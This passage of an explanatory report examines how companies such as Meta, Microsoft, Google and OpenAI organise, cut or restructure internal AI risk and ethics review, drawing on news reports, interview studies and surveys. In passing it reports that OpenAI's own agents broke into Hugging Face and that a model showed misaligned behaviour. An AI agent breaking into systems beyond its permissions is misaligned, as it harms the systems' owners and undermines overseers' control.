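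Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, was auditing those decisions, and would still use human experts for new and complicated issues. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that AI was "not making risk decisions at Meta" and that NPR had mischaracterised the plan. Sherman said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and a system applies them. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

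The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because when humans write a rule and software applies it, either can be said to have made the decision. The more important issue is who decides that a project is routine. A product team that doesn't understand a risk may leave it out of the questionnaire even when answering honestly.

Audits of the automated decisions would catch only some of these mistakes. Suppose a company has 1,000 projects, 50 of which carry a serious risk. The system sends 100 projects to human reviewers, including 45 of the risky ones, and decides the other 900 itself. If auditors check a random 5% of those 900, they have less than a one in four chance of finding any of the five risky ones. They would do better to concentrate on projects that affect children or use a new kind of data. Meta did not tell NPR what share of decisions it audits.

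Meta laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In a memo to staff, Protti attributed the cuts to the move from manual reviews to "a more consistent and automated process". The cuts don't contradict Meta's promise to keep experts for difficult cases, but fewer people remain to handle those cases or notice when the system has sorted one wrongly.

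By March 2026, AI was at the core of the programme. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), by then chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that AI finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and looks for problems throughout product development. Protti said this made reviews faster and more accurate. Continuous checks could be an improvement if they reach engineers while a design is still easy to change. But Protti runs the programme, so the claim of greater accuracy needs independent support.

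Meta has published better evidence about a different system, which reviews code changes. Nagappan (2026) reports in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Much of that gap may exist because the system selects low-risk changes. The results show that automation can handle many routine technical changes, but problems with code often appear quickly, while harm to teenagers may take years to appear and be hard to trace to one feature.

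*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta employees complained that automated moderation was missing nuance and that the remaining human teams were too small. Meta disputed this and said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts that broke its rules. Content moderation is separate from product risk review, and neither claim is much evidence about how well that review works, but similar staff cuts there could leave too few people to handle the cases that are hard for software.

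### How often a review stops a product

Microsoft publishes more about its reviews than most companies, but the account of releases in its 2026 report doesn't include the number of launches that reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. Every product it describes from review to release reached users. Such examples are natural in a report meant to build trust, but the cases left out would best show whether reviewers can resist a determined product team.

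Microsoft said in an earlier report that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Without a number, readers can't tell whether this happens every month or has happened only a few times since 2019. Google's 2018 account was slightly more informative because Walker separated projects that fitted the principles from those Google had modified or held back, though without giving a figure for each group.

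Even a count of cancelled launches would be hard to interpret. A review office that stops nothing may be weak, or it may give such good early advice that teams drop bad ideas before submitting them. A high count could mean that the office is strong or that the company involves it too late. It would therefore help to count changes to products as well. Before Microsoft released its first in-house image generator, for example, its team found that a harmless request for people on a trampoline could produce pictures of children. The team tightened the filter, accepting that this would also block some harmless images.

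Such a change cost Microsoft little compared with cancelling a product. To judge their influence, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers asked for something expensive, such as a delay of several months, how often they got it, and how often executives overruled them. Companies could publish these totals without naming unreleased products or revealing how to attack them.

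## What happened when companies moved or dissolved review teams

Companies rarely reveal how often executives overrule reviewers, but closing or moving a whole review team usually makes the news. When Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI did so, they often said they were improving how they handled AI's risks, while former staff and outside critics thought they were weakening a check on AI development.

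### Earlier cases at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. It was to meet four times that year and could not block products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council after a week, saying it could not work as intended. The council had not yet given any advice, and Google's internal reviewers carried on as before.

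Google's Ethical AI team, part of its research division, lost both its leaders in a dispute with the company. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were two of the nine people who had designed the SMACTR audit procedure. In December 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google responded that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had been fired. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said the paper ignored research on reducing those risks. Two months later, Google fired Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company, after she had searched old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

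Google kept the team and put it under another executive, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. The team therefore still reported up to the head of research, as it had before the dispute. After the reorganisation, a research group's managers could still decide whether its critical findings came out, which was the problem the dispute had exposed.

In 2021, Twitter's machine-learning ethics team showed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter mostly stopped using the tool. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off nearly all of the team a week later, along with about half of the company. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs are weak evidence about placement, because Musk was making cuts almost everywhere in the company.

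Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people at its largest in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the last seven or so in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The company said it still had its Office of Responsible AI and was spending more on the work overall. Former team members said product teams often didn't know how to apply the office's rules, and that executives were rushing to get OpenAI's models to customers.

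Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products. Meta said the change would help it meet future needs and that the staff would keep working on responsible AI across the company. By some accounts, the team already had little freedom to act without first negotiating with many other groups.

Microsoft kept its central office and cut people who worked closely with designers, whereas Meta broke up a central team and moved its members closer to the products. Critics saw both changes as retreats. They may have been right both times, in which case the loss of staff and influence probably mattered more than whether review was central or close to the products.

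### How OpenAI closed three teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2023. That year it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess their dangers, and Superalignment would study how to keep AI that surpasses humans aligned with human intentions.

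OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power. This was a large promise because computing is OpenAI's main expense, as the law and national security website Lawfare pointed out. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. By then, OpenAI had been moving team members to other projects for weeks, according to Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*. OpenAI said the moves would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research.

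Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike also said in a resignation statement that safety had taken second place to products. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but the complaint about computing power was specific enough that OpenAI could have rebutted it with figures if it was wrong.

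More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 employees had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do), and that only about 16 remained. He did not think anyone had planned this, and described it as "people sort of individually giving up". If his estimate is roughly right, the company lost far more expertise than the closure of one team would suggest.

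OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. The team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, wanted more freedom to publish. Some of the team's work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

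In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team and reassigned the team's seven employees, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI has described the team's job in quite different ways. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes the company as saying the team worked to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, while Data Phoenix quotes it as calling the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI said the closure was a routine reorganisation and the members would do similar work in their new roles.

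| Team | Main work | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling future AI | Closed in May 2024 | Other research projects |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AGI | Closed in October 2024 | Partly to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Closed in early 2026 | Other teams |
| Safety Systems | Safety of models for release | New reporting line in July 2026 | Under the vice president of research and safety |
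| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Disputed, July 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

The first three closures are weaker evidence about review than the headlines suggest, because none of the teams appears to have been responsible for approving models for release. Superalignment did research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment may not have checked anything. Closing them could still have weakened reviews indirectly, because a company that loses its safety researchers has fewer people who know what to test for. The two changes in July 2026 involved teams much closer to the decision to launch.

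### The merger of safety and research

That month Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), an article for *Wired*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

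Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. Chen told *Wired* that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Critics responded that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site TNW. TNW counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. This makes it harder to tell what changed in July, especially since Zeff does not name Heidecke's previous manager. If Heidecke already reported to a research executive, the merger added a layer of management but took away little independence.

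Glaese had also led alignment work, so the merger put safety under someone with an interest in it. But Glaese is now responsible for both the research schedule and the people who may ask to delay it. Those responsibilities will sometimes conflict, for example when a test shows that a model needs another month of work.

There is no clear before-and-after result. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same week news broke of Heidecke's departure, and acknowledged that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. But staff must have done most of the work on GPT-5.6 under the old structure, so its faults are not evidence against the new structure.

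### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams, with different senior employees now handling biological and cyber risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarises the report, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would bring about "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI also described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing. A source told the *Financial Times* that staff were increasingly anxious that the company was not focused enough.

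OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

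In both accounts, each kind of risk has its own senior leader, and neither account names a new head of preparedness. They differ on whether the people under those leaders still form one team, and perhaps on where the leaders are placed in the company. TNW wrote that people inside the teams shipping the product now made the judgement about a dangerous model. If they all report to Jain, as OpenAI says, they still belong to a common safety organisation, although under the July memo Jain reports to the executive in charge of research.

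Losing a single leader would matter even if OpenAI is right about the team. Scandinaro held the post for only about five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. If nobody holds the post now, the company has one fewer person whose main job is to consider all the catastrophic risks together.

OpenAI continued its assessments after the change. In early August, it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, a decision that depended on the kind of judgement the Preparedness team existed to inform. So the company could still slow down a model. But it had just dealt with a break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents, which may have made everyone more careful, and it has not said who decided on the pause.

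### The departures and dismissals that followed

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*). If so, Bakalar's departure may have changed ethics review more than the better-known reorganisations did, because there was no other ethicist to take over. Achiam had left in July after nine years. Tom's Guide rightly warns against assuming that all these people left for the same reason.

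OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not publish the details.

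Korbak and Balesni said managers had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, and Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In Wang's case, OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it. They also say Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

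OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). As with Mitchell's dismissal from Google in 2021, outsiders can't check the accusation or the defence without seeing the records.

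The firings could discourage other reviewers even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the investigation were still developing while they worked on it, and that remaining employees now have to guess what they may tell outsiders. They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules. Written rules would take little effort to write and would also help OpenAI, which could cite the specific rule an employee had broken.

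They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That did not happen, at least in the short term. In November, OpenAI included METR in its pilot of on-site assessments.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety delivered news of the dismissal in a meeting, after which a guard took Korbak's badge. If that is accurate, having their own chief doesn't necessarily protect safety staff from dismissal, because the chief is also a manager who has to enforce the company's rules. Someone outside that chain of command would have to hear an appeal. The three addressed their letter to the board's safety committee, among others, but only after losing their jobs.

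### Does it help to spread reviewers among builders?

Supporters of these moves argue that reviewers who work beside the engineers hear about risky designs early enough to change them. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten.

Superalignment's history gives some support to the argument that a separate team has little influence if it depends on other managers for what it needs. A co-founder helped lead the team, and the company publicly promised it resources, but Leike said it ran short of computing power.

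Opponents of these changes argue that reviewers need some distance from the teams whose work they review to be able to object, and that someone has to consider all the risks together. For example, one specialist might find that a new model can break into poorly defended networks, but only when a person picks the target. Another might find that it can plan and carry out research for days without help. Neither result would cross a danger threshold, but together they would suggest that the model might be able to choose targets and attack them on its own. A team that shares an office and a leader would have a good chance of noticing this and ordering a combined test, while separate specialists might each send their superiors a reassuring summary.

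Some people at OpenAI should still see the risks as a whole, so the claim that nobody does is too strong. Jain oversees the specialists, and the Safety Advisory Group still reviews major launches. But the group's members have other duties, so they have less time than a full-time team to look for connections between risks.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating where reviewers work and who has authority over them as one decision. A company can move reviewers next to the builders without changing who sets their pay or can overrule them. Safety teams that work nearby can get the early information Chen wants without reporting to an executive who also runs research. That reporting line is the harder part of the July merger to justify. Chen's memo cites better coordination, and one manager can probably settle disputes faster than two. But some of those disputes are useful because they force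 a safety objection up to someone more senior.

OpenAI could support its case by showing that safety staff now get more designs changed before the final tests, or delay more launches, than they used to. It has published no such comparison. The August pause is encouraging, but it is only one decision made under unusual public scrutiny.

The other cases can't settle the question either, because so much else changed at the same time. Twitter had a new owner, and Microsoft was cutting jobs while rushing to release new products. Over about two months in mid-2026, OpenAI changed its reporting lines, lost several leaders, prepared to go public, dealt with a serious security incident and found that its next model might be far more dangerous than the last. If its reviews got better or worse that summer, nobody could confidently say which of these was the cause.

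The cases that become public are also a poor sample. Reporters hear from people who lost their jobs or resigned in protest, and much less from reviewers whose move to an engineering team went well. Even if most such moves went well, newspapers would mostly cover the ones that went badly. Teams that stay where they are get even less attention. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team would be a useful comparison for OpenAI's merger, but no closure prompted its former members to describe how often anyone listened to them.

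## What staff report in interviews, field studies and surveys

Researchers have also interviewed current review staff, usually on condition of anonymity. Their accounts are less dramatic than the news stories about closed teams. Many describe colleagues who agree that AI should be fair and safe but have no time because a launch is coming up.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Archana Ahlawat interviewed 26 people at eight American technology companies between February and July 2023, and wrote up the results with Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers who worked on AI ethics, and five were contractors or volunteers. Eighteen worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. The team didn't recruit lawyers or policy staff because it wanted the people closest to the product, so the paper describes legal departments only as ethics staff see them.

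### Teams without a product

One interviewee had worked on a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own. The team's job was to "go out and find the products to work with".

A product team controls the code, the data and the engineers' time. An ethics team needs some of each to test a product, and more to fix it. If no rule requires the product team to help, the ethics team depends on goodwill. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the teams willing to help often had someone with a personal interest in ethics and enough spare time to answer questions. A company that relies on goodwill will tend to check the products whose makers already care about ethics, which are probably not the ones that most need checking.

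Goodwill also takes time to build. A researcher among the first hires on a new ethics team spent much of the job getting to know product teams. Others ran workshops on well-known failures at other companies. These efforts led to some productive projects but left less time for finding and fixing problems. An applied scientist said that in the last few projects, product teams had brought the ethics team in at different stages and given it different amounts of information.

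Employees don't automatically have the access that Raji and colleagues valued. One ethics team couldn't get a connection to the version of a product that customers used, so its members wrote a program to collect the product's outputs, as an outsider might have.

Ethics staff based in product or engineering groups heard more about upcoming plans and could decide earlier what to examine. But a manager inside a group that developed AI products said colleagues sometimes kept release dates secret.

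### What release procedures changed

Ethics staff became better established when companies made ethics review part of releasing a product. The review was usually optional at first, and one interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Senior managers later made it compulsory. Product teams came to expect it, as they already expected privacy and security reviews, and had to think about possible harms beforehand.

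At the companies with the most developed procedures, specific people had to approve a product at each of several checkpoints. The product team had to write documents that set out the risks and compared the system's performance with benchmarks or across groups of users. Senior leaders seemed to read these documents carefully, and sometimes questioned results that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff could demand essential changes before release and leave slower ones for a later version.

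The paperwork also helped companies identify the models they needed to review. Some had no good record of which models they used or what data had gone into them, and in some cases the original developers had left.

Still, the procedures gave ethics staff more control over finding problems than over fixing them. A scientist whose company had clear guidelines and a release procedure joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." One team got a fairness measure built into the software its company used to compare product versions, but could not make anyone act on the results. Elsewhere, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team would not restrict a feature it hoped to sell, but agreed to be more careful in other parts of the system.

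Three arguments tended to work: that the law required a change, that the change would make the product better, or that the company was already in a crisis. The legal argument was the most powerful. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement".

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Ethics staff get things done when their concerns match what regulators or large groups of customers want, and struggle otherwise. For example, an engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that so little content wouldn't affect its main targets. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to start work when fairness conflicted strongly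 with product results and there was no legal risk.

The invented hiring assistant from earlier marks down applicants for career gaps. That flaw would probably get attention because it disadvantages women and might break discrimination law. If the assistant instead marked down people who had changed careers late in life, a reviewer might find the flaw just as easily but fail to get it fixed.

Several interviewees did not want more power. They thought product managers should make the final decision because product managers also have to consider cost and usefulness. That is a fair point, although people who seldom get their way may also come to see advising as their proper role.

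Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether a review has any effect. A company could count how often managers approve updates that exceed the company's limit on bias.

### Called in late

Two other interview studies found ethics staff in an even weaker position. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. The researchers worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, and found some of the interviewees through referrals. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

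Most respondents described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Some had learned to use the threat of such pressure, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours spent at talks and other events. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI paid for the study. One of its four authors, Andrew Smart, worked at Google and had helped design SMACTR. The team contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The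 sample may therefore leave out the most tightly controlled companies.

Product teams often consulted these ethics workers after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Any serious finding then led to a scramble. When the ethics workers joined at the idea stage, their suggestions could change the project's direction. An interviewee with a background in philosophy thought that involving ethics workers very early would prevent most of the product teams' anger about delays.

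This is some of the most direct testimony in favour of reviewing during development, because it comes from people who had also tried late review. Reviewers might be expected to want this, since an earlier role is usually a bigger one. But late review visibly affected the kind of fix companies chose. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had stopped recommending new data in most cases and looked for fixes that a team could add at the end. Another described a company-wide list of blocked terms, added before public demonstrations of new products, that broke other systems.

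Ali and colleagues explain much of this with an idea from sociology called decoupling, a gap between an organisation's policy and what its staff do or achieve. In their example, a head teacher can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Even if the teachers follow it, the pupils may learn no more than before. Similarly, an AI company could require a fairness test that nobody runs, or its engineers could run the test every time but never change a product because of the results. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing the second problem, because the paperwork would be in order.

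One interviewee, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed its fairness team because launches already went through review, and that ethical problems rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team there. Six replied, and only one had. Six replies are far too few to support a percentage, but the teams can't have been very prominent.

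Company targets made the gap worse. Managers rewarded engineers for raising revenue or user numbers, but ethics staff had no comparable figure to offer. When ethics staff showed engineers how to test a model's fairness, some asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no agreed answer. Raji and colleagues had left the same question open in 2020.

Frequent reorganisations did further damage. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. If reviewers get their information through personal contacts, a reorganisation can cut them off from it even when nobody loses a job or formal power. A written release procedure would survive a reorganisation better than those contacts would.

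### The personal risk of objecting

Where no rule required a review, staff who wanted to stop a product had to start a conflict. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Sam said that being "very loud" about slowing a project down was risky because the process did not provide for it. Another, Dave, had started the ethics work at his company and later left. He expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to act as the whistleblower, with no protection. He thought companies were giving the job of delivering this kind of news to people who were too junior to make the decision.

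Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

Ethics work also put pay and promotion at risk. The volunteers in Rakova's study had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and some endangered their careers by doing it. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees were laid off before or after their interviews.

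Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how a fictional AI company should change. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to investors and directors, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. Giving so many people a veto could stop a lot of harmless products. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they didn't have to run a company under the rules they proposed.

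A gate would be a more modest remedy for Dave's problem. A reviewer who withholds approval at a gate is doing the job as written, and the manager who wants to launch has to ask for an exception. In an advisory review, the reviewer has to start the argument. The reviewer might worry about promotion in either case, but with a gate could at least cite the company's rules in defence.

### Review boards in health care and finance

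Technology companies may be a poor guide to what is possible elsewhere. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between July and September 2023 with 17 people who built, used or evaluated AI in several industries. All three researchers worked at RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina.

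Eight of the 17 people worked at an organisation with a committee that reviewed algorithms. They included all four people in health care and both people at financial companies.

| Sector | Boards | What they reviewed | Could they stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 4 | Everything at two, documents at one, and systems whose developers asked for a review at one | Three could |
| Finance | 2 | Everything, with more scrutiny for higher risks | Both could |
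| Technology | 1 | Documents | No |
| Government | 1 | Depended on the risk | No |

Health and finance companies already had to satisfy regulators about other risks, so they were used to committees that could say no. When Hadley and colleagues asked what made such arrangements work, ten people named a connection to existing bodies, such as those for privacy or risk management, and six named support from leaders. Thirteen saw a conflict with profit as an obstacle, which suggests that finance and health care companies also faced some of the pressures that Ahlawat found at technology companies.

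The boards worked at very different speeds. A finance company could approve a low-risk model almost immediately and a complicated one in two to four weeks. A health organisation could take more than a year to review a system connected to patients' electronic records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to finish reviews on time because the volunteers' main jobs came first.

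None of the interviewees thought an organisation's existing research ethics board was enough, and six named specific problems. These boards deal with research, so they have no role in most commercial products, and even in research they often exempt projects that only use existing data. They are not set up to monitor a system for years after its release. An algorithm review board can follow a product from planning to use and include people who know the technology and the business. One health organisation required both kinds of review.

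Hadley and colleagues conclude that algorithm review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence is mostly that people who had such boards valued them and that most people without one liked the idea. Almost nobody could define success. Some organisations counted reviews or overdue repairs, and one interviewee in finance pointed to the lack of public failures, but a board that approved everything could do well on any of these measures for years.

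### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Interviewees can only report what they remember and are willing to share. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) also spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an AI audit. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through Oxford University, and the two researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good news.

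AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and fairly independent business areas. In November 2020 it published ethical principles for AI, including promises that its systems would be fair and that humans would oversee them. Each business area then developed its own way of following the principles. The company supported this work with a central guide, an advice service and a board for high-risk uses.

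AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit, and an outside professional services firm carried it out in the last quarter of 2021. Gomez and colleagues later favoured a similar arrangement. The auditors examined the company's procedures and then looked at selected projects in more depth, through documents and interviews. They didn't test any models or read any code. One puzzled employee asked what the questions had to do with AI.

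Even this fairly light audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the principles into practice.

Most of the resistance was about what counted as AI. The internal auditors wanted a broad definition so they wouldn't miss any risks. Some managers and statisticians in the research and IT departments feared that this would add red tape to methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the work as standard large-scale analysis.

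AstraZeneca used a list of examples to settle which systems its rules covered. The rules applied to an automated test that helped decide which treatment group a patient joined in a clinical trial, but not to an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. This was a sensible compromise, but it didn't give the company a full list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. Nobody suggests that a business area hid anything, but auditors who have to ask the people under audit what to look at are less independent than their formal position suggests.

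The business areas also understood risk differently. Researchers who handled patient data thought of harm to patients, while sales staff tended to think of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi conclude that a company should check compliance with laws and fixed rules the same way everywhere, but adapt more open-ended questions about what might go wrong to each business area. This fits the evidence well. Central staff are unlikely to know every way a clinical trial can go wrong, but two departments have little reason to follow different versions of the same privacy law.

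Both central and local staff could learn little about systems bought from other companies. One employee said they had tried and failed to get access to the data behind one such system. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only what it builds itself, its riskiest projects may move to suppliers.

The audit had some effect before it began. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles and set up procedures they would otherwise have left for later. But some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the central guide when the auditors arrived. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether any AI system became safer.

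Fixing a bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design, according to a 2010 paper on software development. The ratio may be quite different for a trained model, where a fix can mean collecting new data and training again, so the figure is a reason to expect savings from early checks, not an estimate of their size.

### Which departments hold the work

These interviews all took place between 2019 and 2023, before the current generation of models and before AI agents were in wide use. They also provide little information about red teamers. Ahlawat and colleagues counted red teaming as ethics work when recruiting participants, but didn't report red teamers' experiences separately. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 described risks much like those that worried Dave, but three people in a dispute with their employer are not a representative sample.

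Surveys are more recent and reach more people, but their questions are simpler. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) is based on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, which the IAPP ran in spring 2024. The IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so both have an interest in showing that the field matters. Half of the AI governance staff worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Fuelle and Sentinella found no clear best practice on whether to create a separate team or add the work to an existing one.

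In a survey of nearly 500 respondents by the consultancy McKinsey and Stanford University, the main departments in charge were technology, information security and compliance, according to *AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. IAPP's *A View From DC* adds that companies had been moving responsibility from data and analytics departments to dedicated AI governance staff, and that the number of these roles grew by 17% in a year.

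The two surveys probably differ partly because they asked different people. McKinsey and Stanford polled business leaders. For its 2025 survey, the IAPP approached its own members, who work mainly on privacy (*Organizational Digital Governance Report*, 2025). If it found its 2024 respondents the same way, privacy and legal teams would feature heavily.

The department that reviews AI matters because, according to Ahlawat's interviewees, legal objections are the only ones that reliably stop a product team. Reviewers in the legal or compliance department can raise those objections, but they may have less reason to raise harms that no law covers. Placing AI review there could therefore give reviewers more influence over products but narrow the range of harms they consider.

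Evidence on who leads the work is less complete. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 850 organisations, in which 56% relied entirely on a chief data officer or someone in a similar post to make sure they used AI responsibly. Four of the 17 people they interviewed themselves worked at organisations where one person could approve algorithms, and three of those organisations also had a review board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of a single decision-maker but worried about overwork, narrow expertise and conflicts of interest. A chief data officer whose main task is to get more use out of the company's data would have such a conflict.

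A department's name also does not show whom a specialist reports to. Someone in the legal department could report directly to the general counsel or sit several levels below. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 35% of respondents named a lack of senior representation for AI governance as an obstacle.

Many companies seem to have given AI governance to people who already had another job. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of privacy staff had taken on extra duties, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance, or about 54% of everyone surveyed. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Some companies may therefore be asking smaller teams to do more, although the two surveys had different respondents.

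### Where surveys and interviews disagree

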